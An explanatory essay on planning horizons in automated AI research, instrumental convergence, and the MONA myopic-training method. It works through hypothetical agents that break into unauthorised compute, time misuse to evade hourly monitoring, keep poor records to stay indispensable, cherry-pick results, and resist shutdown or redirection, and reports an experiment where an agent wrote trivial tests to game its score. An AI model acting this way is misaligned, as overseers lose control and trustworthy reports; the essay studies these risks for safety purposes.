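# Planning Horizons in Automated Research and the Incentive to Acquire Resources or Avoid Shutdown

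## Automated research and the different meanings of "horizon"

Automated research is scientific work that an AI system carries out with little or no human help between the instruction and the result. Such a system, called a research agent, combines a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code) with tools such as a search engine, a file store, a terminal for running programs, and often a cluster of processors for training other models. AI research has become an early testing ground because its experiments are programs and a computer can check many of the results.

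OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of agent use among the company's researchers, estimates that in October 2026 agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. In September, the company had described its agents as a research intern, able to do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

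Projects lasting months would be the next step, and they revive the old worry that an agent with almost any aim far in the future may have reasons to gather computing power and avoid shutdown. One proposed answer is to split research into short episodes and reward each one separately. How much that achieves depends on which horizon is short, because "horizon" can mean at least four different quantities.

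### What happens in one episode

An episode is one bounded run of an agent, from the instruction until the agent stops, after which someone scores the work or takes it over. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent is asked how the length of the warmup phase affects the training of a model with seven billion parameters. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the adjustments to the model grow gradually to full size. The agent searches the literature, forms a testable hypothesis, writes training scripts with proper controls, runs them and computes statistics from the logs. When an experiment fails, the agent has to detect the failure and try again with other settings. Finally, it writes a report.

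Working systems follow much the same order. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which checks its ideas against a database of published papers, runs experiments, and writes a journal-style note after each one for use in later planning and in the paper. An automated reviewer then assesses the manuscript. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fixes in advance what its main result must show, then proposes, tests and reflects in a loop until the evidence supports the idea. Even a short episode therefore involves some looking ahead, because a note from the second experiment may only become useful in the fifth.

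The aim normally comes from a person. In the most autonomous setup that *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes, a researcher supplies the goals, metrics, constraints and approaches that have failed. The agent runs the experiments and updates a report and a to-do file, while the researcher checks in occasionally to change priorities. Agents can also choose the research question. The coding agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) did so repeatedly, within an area set by one or two sentences of its instructions, and produced five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality.

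### How scores turn into behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that uses scores to adjust an agent's behaviour. The agent attempts a task, a person or a checking program gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the actions that led to high rewards become more likely in similar situations. The agent does not need to know that rewards exist, let alone value them, because the reward is applied to its parameters from outside.

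In a common version, the algorithm judges the action at step t by its return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the last step of the episode, T, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … (up to step T)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count toward an action's return, which is the weighted sum of the rewards that follow it. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps later carries about 35% of its full weight, and one fifty steps later carries about 0.5%. Rewards after step T, the last step counted, carry no weight. With γ at 0, only the action's immediate reward counts, which researchers call myopic reward. Training makes an action more likely if its return is higher than what the agent usually gets from the same situation.

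Suppose an agent spends the first hour of an eight-hour day writing a tool that speeds up its work for the other seven hours. If the agent gets a single undiscounted score at the end of the day, a high score reinforces writing the tool. Under myopic reward, writing the tool is reinforced only if whoever scores the first hour already considers the tool useful.

### Resources and self-preservation as subgoals

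An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share several such subgoals, which he called drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The two relevant here are resource acquisition and self-preservation. The chess-playing robot in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates both. A robot built to win chess games can't win them if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. It also has a reason to acquire more resources, because they would help it win.

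Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the observation into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because achieving them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have good instrumental reasons to do something without such an urge, as people do when they file their tax returns.

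Time matters in both accounts. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future" has a reason to preserve itself, because it can do more for that goal if it is still running later. Omohundro adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that resources acquired early remain useful for longer, and that an efficiency improvement takes effort once but benefits the system for the rest of its life. Without a later period, most of these gains disappear.

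A goal can be small and still have no deadline. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, provided that doing so had no downside and no better action was available. Bostrom also allows that acquiring resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it.

Philosophers dispute how strong these pressures are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's own desires, but not towards survival. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that Gallow would give no better than even odds that such an agent promotes its own survival. Clark replies that if a goal needs the agent to keep running for some span, an earlier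 shutdown necessarily sets the goal back, whatever holds across random goals. His reply assumes that the agent treats its objective as settled and sees no corrective value in human intervention, and he grants that knowing an incentive's direction does not establish its size. Clark's framing is probably more useful for research agents, because developers do not choose research goals at random and have some say in how long a goal needs the agent to run.

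### Four quantities that can come apart

Task length is the working time a skilled human would need for the task, however long the agent takes. Run length is the clock time for which the set-up lets an agent work before something stops or resets it. The reward horizon is how far after an action a reward can still influence whether training reinforces that action. The goal horizon is how far into the future the agent's own plans aim to bring about outcomes.

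Task length and run length are easy to confuse, and METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a correction on this point. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures how much human labour the model can replace, not how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A task that takes a person 16 hours might therefore take an agent one hour. An agent's run can also be longer than the human labour it replaces. For example, an agent may monitor a training job for two days when the job would need perhaps twenty minutes of a person's attention.

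OpenAI's usage reporting for its coding agent Codex also separates task size from running time. It gives the share of individual users who have requested work that would take a person more than an hour (70.2% by May 2026) separately from the hours that agents run each day. Total running time is a poor guide to the length of each run. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a news account of OpenAI's November study, gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. With eight-hour workdays, that is about 46 hours of running time per day, so several agents must have been running at once, possibly each for only a short time.

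A developer can shorten the reward horizon without shortening the task. For a 16-hour task, the developer may give one score at the end, or a hundred scores that each apply only to the step just taken. Task length doesn't determine the goal horizon either. Cleaning a data file takes a person ten minutes, but an agent may do it just to have a clean file or as the first step in a six-month plan.

Run length is also only loosely related to the other two horizons. An agent can work for a week without a reset even if training rewarded each action only for its immediate score. Ten-minute runs have a long reward horizon if the developer waits a month to see which of them led to a better model before rewarding them. A thermostat runs for years, but its goal concerns only the current temperature. An agent that stops after an hour can plan half a year ahead if it expects a later run to continue from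 its notes. Bostrom similarly notes that a software agent that can copy itself may care little whether one particular process survives, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

That leaves the reward horizon and the goal horizon, and most of the difficulty is in how they relate. Suppose a developer trains an agent entirely on one-hour episodes, and a user then instructs it to pursue a six-month aim. In training, the agent was never rewarded for anything it had done more than an hour earlier. Whether it plans six months ahead depends on how its training generalises, which episode length alone does not determine.

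Trained agents sometimes learn goals other than the rewarded one. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes the CoinRun experiment, in which agents learned a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles competently and ran to the end of the level. The mismatch was in what the agents pursued, not in how far ahead they planned, so it shows only that reward doesn't fully determine goals. The paper also cites a finding that the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, between sooner and later outcomes follow a hyperbolic discount curve (steep for short delays and flatter for long ones), which nobody had explicitly programmed.

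### A programme of 200 experiments

Suppose a laboratory wants a cheaper way to train small language models. It sets aside six months and one computing budget for about 200 experiments, each of which would take a skilled researcher eight hours. Each experiment tests a change such as a warmup schedule, a way of filtering the training data, or a different arrangement of the network's layers. Research like this has been automated on a small scale. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists several precedents, including Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly revises the training code of a small language model and each trial is judged automatically by a fixed measure of training loss or efficiency.

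Two hundred experiments of eight hours each would take one person 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, but they may not count as a 1,600-hour task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. It reserves the longer figure for work that is harder to split up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. The laboratory's programme is therefore an eight-hour task repeated 200 times if it could specify every experiment on the first day, but a longer task if the result of one experiment determines what the next should be.

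| Quantity | One experiment | The whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | 8 human hours | 8 hours if the experiments are independent, up to about 1,600 if each depends on the last |
| Run length | An hour or a day, depending on the agent and on how long the training jobs take | Six months for one continuous agent; a single experiment's run if every agent stops when its experiment ends |
| Reward horizon | One step, or as far as the experiment's final score | No further, unless the developer also trains agents on the programme's final result |
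| Goal horizon | The end of the experiment, if the agent aims at nothing beyond it | Six months, for whoever or whatever steers the programme |

Resource acquisition would show up in how an agent uses the shared budget. An agent that aims only at a good result for experiment 40 may still have a reason to claim more processors for the evening. If the agent is instead working towards the six-month target, it has a reason to reserve processors for experiments 41 to 200 and to prevent the programme from being shut down in its third week.

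### The claim in four premises

The case for short, separately rewarded episodes rests on four premises:

1. Instrumental subgoals need time to pay off.
2. Myopic reward stops training from reinforcing them.
3. Agents rewarded in this way do not acquire longer goals by another route.
4. Laboratories can do useful research in such pieces without a long-term goal reappearing in the whole.

If all four hold, the laboratory can run its 200 experiments with agents that have little reason to hoard processors or resist a stop.

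The premise about payoff concerns the goal horizon and is a matter of degree. Within eight hours, a model may gain enough from a second processor to justify asking for one, but not enough from another team's cluster to justify breaking into it. The premise about myopic reward concerns only training. If it holds, the later benefits of having resources will not lead training to strengthen a habit of gathering them. The model could still have already learned the habit from its training text, or a scorer could reward a resource grab immediately because it looks good.

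The argument needs the third premise to get from the reward horizon to the goal horizon, and CoinRun is a reason not to take that premise for granted. An instruction, and perhaps notes from an earlier run, can supply a goal with a longer horizon even if no reward ever favoured one.

The last premise depends on the coordinator, the person or system that divides the programme into subtasks, assigns them and combines the results. The coordinator has to read the result of experiment 40 and choose experiment 41 with the six-month target in mind. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities, so people there hold this kind of long-term aim. Once an automated researcher takes over that job, it holds the long-term aim itself, and giving the agents beneath it short episodes does not shorten its own goal horizon.

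## When extra resources and continued operation are worth pursuing

The case for short episodes starts from the premise that extra resources and continued operation take time to benefit an agent. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much time. It makes the strong assumption that the agent wants only to make as much research progress as possible before its goal horizon ends. It does not yet consider how training rewards the agent.

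### A break-even point

Suppose progress matters to the agent for another H hours. If it works normally throughout, it makes H hours' worth of progress. Alternatively, it can spend k hours getting into computing equipment that it has no permission to use, and then work faster by a fraction b for the remaining H − k hours. The detour pays if

(1 + b)(H − k) > H

which is the same as H > k(1 + b)/b. With three hours of preparation and a 25% speed-up, the break-even point is 15 hours. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would make 6.25 hours' worth of progress, a loss of 1.75 hours. An agent that runs round the clock for six months has 4,320 hours and would gain about 1,076.

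The premise holds for these numbers, but it can fail if they change. If the break-in takes half an hour, the break-even point falls to two and a half hours, and even the eight-hour agent gains almost 1.4 hours. If the extra equipment doubles the agent's speed, three hours of preparation is worthwhile in any run longer than six hours. Agents work quickly, and a password left in a configuration file could cut the preparation to minutes. A laboratory that relies on short episodes therefore also has to block quick gains, including those from tampering with the score.

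Discounting later progress can have the same effect as a deadline. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical account of an ideal learning agent, notes that a discount factor γ introduces a time scale of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent never has to stop but values each hour's progress at γ times that of the hour before. The three-hour detour is then worthwhile if 1.25 × γ³ is greater than 1. This requires a γ above about 0.928, which gives a time scale of about 14 hours, close to the 15-hour deadline. Other kinds of discounting give less protection. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* recommends weights that fall with the square of the time step, which produce an agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age. Such an agent's horizon could start out too short for the detour to be worthwhile and become long enough just because the agent keeps running.

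### The risk of getting caught

Now suppose that, with probability p, the laboratory catches the agent at the moment of acquisition and stops it for good. The agent then loses everything it would still have achieved, so the detour pays only if

(1 − p)(1 + b)(H − k) > H

When H is large, the three hours of preparation hardly matter and the condition approaches p < b/(1 + b). With a 25% speed-up, this threshold is 20%.

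| Goal horizon | Change in progress if nobody catches the agent | Risk of a permanent stop at which the attempt breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | −1.75 hours | Never pays |
| 15 hours | 0 | 0% |
| 40 hours | +6.25 hours | 13.5% |
| One week (168 hours) | +38.25 hours | 18.5% |
| Six months (4,320 hours) | +1,076 hours | 19.9% |

With a longer planning horizon, the agent's potential gains can outweigh the fixed cost. Beyond about a week, however, extending the horizon barely raises the risk worth taking, because the agent's potential losses grow along with its potential gains.

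This ceiling depends on the penalty. If the laboratory only takes the equipment back and lets the agent carry on, the agent loses three hours when an attempt fails. An attempt with an 80% chance of failure is then worthwhile for an agent with any horizon longer than 63 hours, and for the six-month agent it would be worthwhile even with a 99% chance of failure.

The agent may also be able to lower the risk. Suppose another 100 hours of preparation would cut the chance of a permanent stop from 30% to 10%. That plan is worthwhile for horizons beyond about 927 hours, or 39 days. The ceiling on acceptable risk stays at 20%, but a long-horizon agent has enough time to get below it. Training could also lower the risk. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that negative feedback on visible power-seeking could inadvertently reward discreet power-seeking, because acquiring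 power often leads to outcomes that score well. This would reduce p without changing the agent's reasons for trying.

Continuous monitoring reduces the incentive to take extra equipment more than a single check does. Suppose the break-in is safe, but every hour of using the equipment carries a 0.1% chance of a permanent stop. An agent that used it for the whole six months could expect only about 1,230 hours' worth of progress, compared with 4,320 without it. Each hour of use gains an extra quarter of an hour's progress but loses, on average, a thousandth of all remaining progress, so using the equipment is worthwhile only when less than 250 hours' worth remains. An agent that reasoned this way would behave well for months and take the equipment in roughly the last ten days.

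### What a stop costs

If someone stops the agent partway through, it can't finish its remaining work. Omohundro's chess-playing robot couldn't play the rest of its game, but the goal of winning that game gives it no reason to keep running afterwards.

With a 5% chance of a stop at the halfway point, an agent with an eight-hour horizon expects to lose 12 minutes, and one with a six-month horizon expects to lose 108 hours. Each agent could sensibly spend up to roughly that much time on removing the risk. Clark distinguishes between an incentive and a regret. The possibility of a stop lowers what an agent can expect to achieve, but it gives the agent an incentive to act only if some way of preventing the stop is worth the effort.

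An agent loses nothing by stopping at the end of an episode if its goal ends there too. But if the agent running experiment 40 of the laboratory's 200 is aiming at the six-month target, the scheduled end of its run interrupts its goal just as an unplanned shutdown would. It still loses nothing if a new agent takes over at experiment 41 and does equally well, but if nobody continues, it loses the contribution of the remaining 160 experiments.

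### What managing a programme adds

An agent that manages a whole research programme has more at stake than one that runs a single experiment, and some of its reasons to seek resources and keep operating come from the job itself.

Suppose the laboratory decides after two months whether to renew the programme's budget, with 2,880 hours remaining and a 20% chance that it cancels them. The manager's expected loss is 576 hours. The manager can reduce this loss by getting good results or by reporting only the experiments that worked. An agent whose goal ends with experiment 40 gains nothing from renewal, even if its result appears in the same report.

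Continuity is also valuable. By the third month, the manager may know why it abandoned a certain arrangement of network layers and which apparent improvements were flukes in the data. If a replacement would need two weeks (336 hours) to recover that knowledge, the laboratory has a good reason to keep the manager. But this also gives the manager a reason to stay hard to replace, for instance by keeping poor records. Clark lists indispensability and influence among an agent's possible responses to human override, alongside compliance and removing the people who can override it, and expects the agent to choose by comparing their disadvantages. Indispensability seems the most worrying of these in a research setting because an agent can achieve it without breaking any rule, and it can look like competence from outside.

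The manager also competes with other teams for equipment. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. If a group of friends are ordering pizza and all of them would go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete when they want different things and will not defer to each other. This can happen with processor time, because two teams can't use the same processor for full-speed training at once. The manager therefore has a reason to keep even reservations it may not need, because another team could take them if it let them go.

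Finally, the manager's superiors may redirect it. In the third month, they might decide they no longer want cheaper training and would rather have a model that answers faster. If the manager's goal is the original target, this is as bad for that goal as a shutdown would be, but if its goal is to advance whatever the laboratory currently wants, it loses nothing. Both goals extend six months ahead, so the laboratory can't predict whether the manager will resist from the length of the goal horizon alone.

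Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, describes why it is difficult to train an agent to accept redirection. An agent that gives up at the first setback is useless on a long project, but one that is too persistent treats human correction as another obstacle to overcome. A good manager has to persist through a failed experiment but yield when instructions change, and practice at overcoming obstacles teaches only persistence.

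### Asking for resources and taking them

Acquiring resources is part of a manager's job. If the next 20 experiments need more processors, the manager ought to ask for them, so the amount of equipment it has gathered is little evidence of whether it is misbehaving. The important test is whether someone with authority over the resource approved its use, knowing what it was for. A budget obtained with falsified results is unauthorised in this sense, even if the right person signed the form.

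Thorstad (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, using himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The calculation treats asking and taking differently. A refused request costs only the time it took to make, just like a failed break-in with a mild penalty, so a long horizon makes even requests with poor odds worthwhile. A laboratory should expect a long-running manager to ask for a lot, and shouldn't read the requests as a warning sign. An open channel for requests also makes theft less attractive. If asking and taking need the same preparation, and r is the chance of refusal, a long-horizon agent that would abide by the answer prefers taking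 only if

p < r × b/(1 + b)

With a 20% chance of refusal, the tolerable risk drops from 20% to 4%. But an agent that doesn't accept a refusal will then tolerate a risk of up to 20%, as before. Generous approvals therefore help most with agents that are already somewhat willing to accept a refusal.

The calculation so far has assumed that the agent has no such respect. Suppose instead that it dislikes breaking rules, and counts the break-in as a loss equal to 100 hours of progress. This loss outweighs the benefit for horizons up to 415 hours, or about 17 days. Over six months, the benefit is more than ten times the loss. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for an extreme case of this kind, in which achievable progress towards a goal outweighs the disvalue of disempowering humanity. An agent that treats permission as a requirement, rather than weighing the lack of it against the benefit,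 will not break in at any horizon. Eight-hour tests could easily miss this difference, because both agents would leave the equipment alone.

### Theorems about power and time preference

Everything above assumes one particular goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what is best for most goals, using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and each state carries a reward. Its theorems concern optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that maximize discounted reward. The discount factor here describes how much the agent itself cares about later rewards, so it belongs with the goal horizon.

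They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

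Their running example is a tiny world in which the agent starts by shutting down, entering a room on the left or entering a room on the right, and can never return to the starting point. In the right-hand room, it can settle permanently in either of two states. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must keep moving to revisit the other. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of one half, the average of one draw. Each of the two states on the right has a power of two thirds, the average of the better of two draws.

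In these theorems, a preference holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the preference as oppose it. The shuffled versions are all the ways of reassigning the same rewards among the states. In the example, whenever the rewards make going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes going right strictly better. Some reward functions that favour going right have no counterpart that favours going left, because the right-hand room offers everything the left-hand room does and more.

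When the rewards in the example are random, how often each action is best depends on how much the agent values future rewards. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state, and shutting down, going left and going right are each best in a third of cases. If the agent instead cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, going right is best in about 47% of cases, going left in about 29% and shutting down in about 24%. Going right is best more often because the agent can then stay in whichever of two states is better. If it goes left, it can only stay in one state or alternate constantly between two.

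Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount factor, though the result allows for ties at γ = 0, as in the example. It also requires symmetries in the environment that they acknowledge are hard to satisfy. Their result on shutdown applies to many more environments but assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. In their Pac-Man illustration, a player who dies immediately reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense when γ is close to 1, which is the claim closest to the laboratory's worry.

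A longer horizon does not always make an agent seek more power, even in this model. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that at γ = 0, in a deterministic world where every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the most power-seeking actions lead to states with the most possible next states. At γ = 1, staying put is as power-seeking as any other action, because an agent with unlimited patience loses nothing by waiting and can still go anywhere it could have gone before. A research manager with a fixed six months has neither a zero horizon nor unlimited patience.

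The theorems also apply only to optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. A language model with a six-month instruction is in a very different situation. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to trained agents, but they grant that such agents are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

### Objections to the convergence argument

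Gallow argues that much of the discussion confuses what would be valuable to have with what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spent hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. The eight-hour agent faces a less extreme version of the same problem. Gallow's distinction is why the calculation needs k and p.

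He finds that random desires favour choices that leave the agent more choices later, but he distinguishes this from a bias towards survival or resources. Having more options can also be a drawback, because a longer menu takes longer to choose from and having more than others can cause resentment. For example, a manager who keeps claiming the shared processors might be resented by others who need them.

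Thorstad objects to predicting behaviour by counting possible goals. An agent acts on the values it has, and it could not necessarily have ended up with different ones easily just because most shuffled versions of its values would favour survival. He compares the agent to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but that doesn't mean the helper was lucky to turn out as he did. To judge how easily the values could have been different, we would need to know how upbringing, or training, produces them.

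He also raises a puzzle about shutdown by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland contains more options than either room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this correctly predicts what agents would do, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to whether agents avoid shutdown.

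These objections seem strong against predictions drawn from the theorems alone, but weaker against the break-even calculation, which starts from a stated goal and doesn't depend on a claim about most goals. Thorstad mainly denies that the leading arguments show agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and an agent that takes another team's processors, as in the laboratory example, seeks far less power than that. He does offer some evidence that language models have better values than the argument assumes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But one answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do four months into a project, with a deadline and a password it could misuse.

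*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different difficulty: the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The calculation stipulates that an action promotes the agent's goal if it raises the expected hours of progress. Progress is much harder to count for a real research aim, such as a cheaper training method.

Tarsney defends a weaker version of the thesis. He measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly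 choose the larger set and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually qualifies, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and so produce whatever would have happened without it. Computing power may also qualify, but Tarsney admits that treating it as useful for every possible end takes quite a bit of idealisation.

Tarsney and Gallow appear to conflict partly because they hold different things fixed. Tarsney's strongest results compare a more powerful position with a less powerful one. They show that the more powerful position is worth some sacrifice, but not how much. Gallow asks about choices in which the options already include that sacrifice.

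Most real options also involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another option lets it raise any one outcome to 50%, leaving the rest at one sixth each. An agent that would be happy with three of the four outcomes does better with the first option, because it can rule out the bad one, but an agent that wants just one outcome does better with the second.

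Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. They are much less predictive when many parties hold power and seeking more is risky and closes off other options. A research manager inside a laboratory is normally in the second situation. If it reserves another hundred processors, it may lose the goodwill of the team next door and draw the attention of whoever reviews the budget, so the laboratory has to consider the manager's actual goal and the drawbacks and risks of each way of pursuing it.

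## Rewarding research one step at a time

The break-even calculations took the agent's goal as given and did not consider training. The second premise is that myopic reward stops training from reinforcing instrumental subgoals. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) turned this idea into a training method and tested it on small tasks.

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The training algorithm is short-sighted because it optimizes each step for that step's score alone. The non-myopic approval comes from an overseer, either a person or another model, that gives higher scores to steps that seem useful for later work.

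The method is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In *MONA*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that rewarding outcomes over long periods strengthens the incentive to pursue instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources and self-preservation. They consider this a particularly dangerous kind of reward hacking.

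### Three training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected return Gₜ, the discounted sum of rewards to the end of the episode. The myopic objective keeps only the first term of that sum, rₜ. MONA is just as short-sighted but splits this one score in two:

rₜᴵ + rₜᴬ

The immediate reward, rᴵ, depends on what the step itself achieved, such as whether a script ran. The approval reward, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help in the rest of the episode. Without the approval reward, a myopic research agent would get no reward for reading the literature, because reading produces no immediate result.

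Both ordinary training and MONA can therefore produce an agent that prepares for later steps. Ordinary training does this by trial and error, reinforcing early steps that lead to high scores later, whether or not anyone understands why they do. Under MONA, however, an early step scores well only if the overseer can see how it will help later.

This works only if the overseer gives each step its approval score without checking what the step led to, because a score based on what happened would be an outcome reward. The overseer can still think for weeks, ask the agent to explain itself, or commission a study of the likely consequences.

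Scoring every step is not enough by itself. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2025), David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out that "process supervision" now usually means scoring each step and then training the agent to maximise the sum. A high score in step 5 then still reinforces whatever the agent did in step 1. A laboratory that rewards its research agents step by step could be training them this way, or it could be reinforcing each step using only that step's score.

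### A request for too many processors

Suppose one of the laboratory's experiments has five steps, and the agent books its processors in the first. It needs eight but asks for 16. In step 5, it uses the spare ones to repeat the final comparison dozens of times and reports only the luckiest run. Whoever scores step 5 sees an impressive result and doesn't know about the other runs. With invented scores between 0 and 1 for each step, the two requests compare as follows:

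| | Asks for 8 | Asks for 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for step 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Scores for steps 2 to 4, added up | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score for step 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| What ordinary training compares (no discounting) | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| What MONA compares when judging step 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training reinforces the larger request, because the extra 0.4 in step 5 outweighs the 0.1 lost in step 1. Discounting would reverse this if γ were below about 0.71, but a bigger gain in step 5 could reverse it again. Under MONA, the size of the gain in step 5 does not affect the reward for step 1, so training favours the smaller request.

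The overseer gave a score of 0.6 only because 16 processors looked like more than the job needed, and did not have to uncover the plan. The method's main attraction is that it could work against tricks nobody has thought of, provided that preparing for them looks slightly worse than doing the task.

If the overseer scored both requests 0.7, MONA would favour neither, and the agent would keep whatever habit it started with. If the agent explained that spare processors would let it check the result with several random seeds, the overseer might give the larger request 0.8, and MONA would reinforce it. Agents trained this way can still learn to ask for resources, but only where the overseer sees a reason to grant them.

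MONA also does not discourage the cherry-picking itself. If the agent has spare processors in step 5 for any reason, it still earns 0.9 in that step by reporting only the best run.

### What the theorem proves

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference formally with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. Some variables are scores that make up the agent's objective. The agent has a control incentive on a variable if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that variable, to one of those scores.

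In ordinary training, the request in step 1 changes how many processors the agent has at step 5, and that number affects a score that the objective includes. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the spare processors still affect the score at step 5, but the objective for step 1 doesn't include that score. By Theorem 3.1, the agent has a control incentive only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval reward.

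The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from which scores the objective includes. The theorem is mainly useful for making the assumptions explicit. One assumption is that later states do not affect the approval score, which would be false if the overseer waited to see the results before scoring a step. Even under the theorem's assumptions, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval score itself, for instance by persuading a human rater that a pointless step is valuable.

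This incentive comes from the training objective, and a trained model may still pursue longer-term goals that it acquired in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that an agent trained with MONA will never carry out a multi-step hack.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Their first experiment resembles research in which an agent helps measure its own success. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each episode had two steps. In step 1, the agent read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. In step 2, the agent wrote a program, and its score depended mostly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

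The team trained the agent with each method using ten random seeds. Both methods used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary training also gave the test-writing step credit for the program's score.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the setup by writing tests that were easy to pass. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned one fixed value. These programs did very well on the agent's own tests but badly on a separate set it had not written. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones. The easy-test strategy appeared during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

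Some features of the set-up were artificial. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which they believe subtly affected learning. They also penalised long programs, which gave the agent a small extra reason to return the list unchanged.

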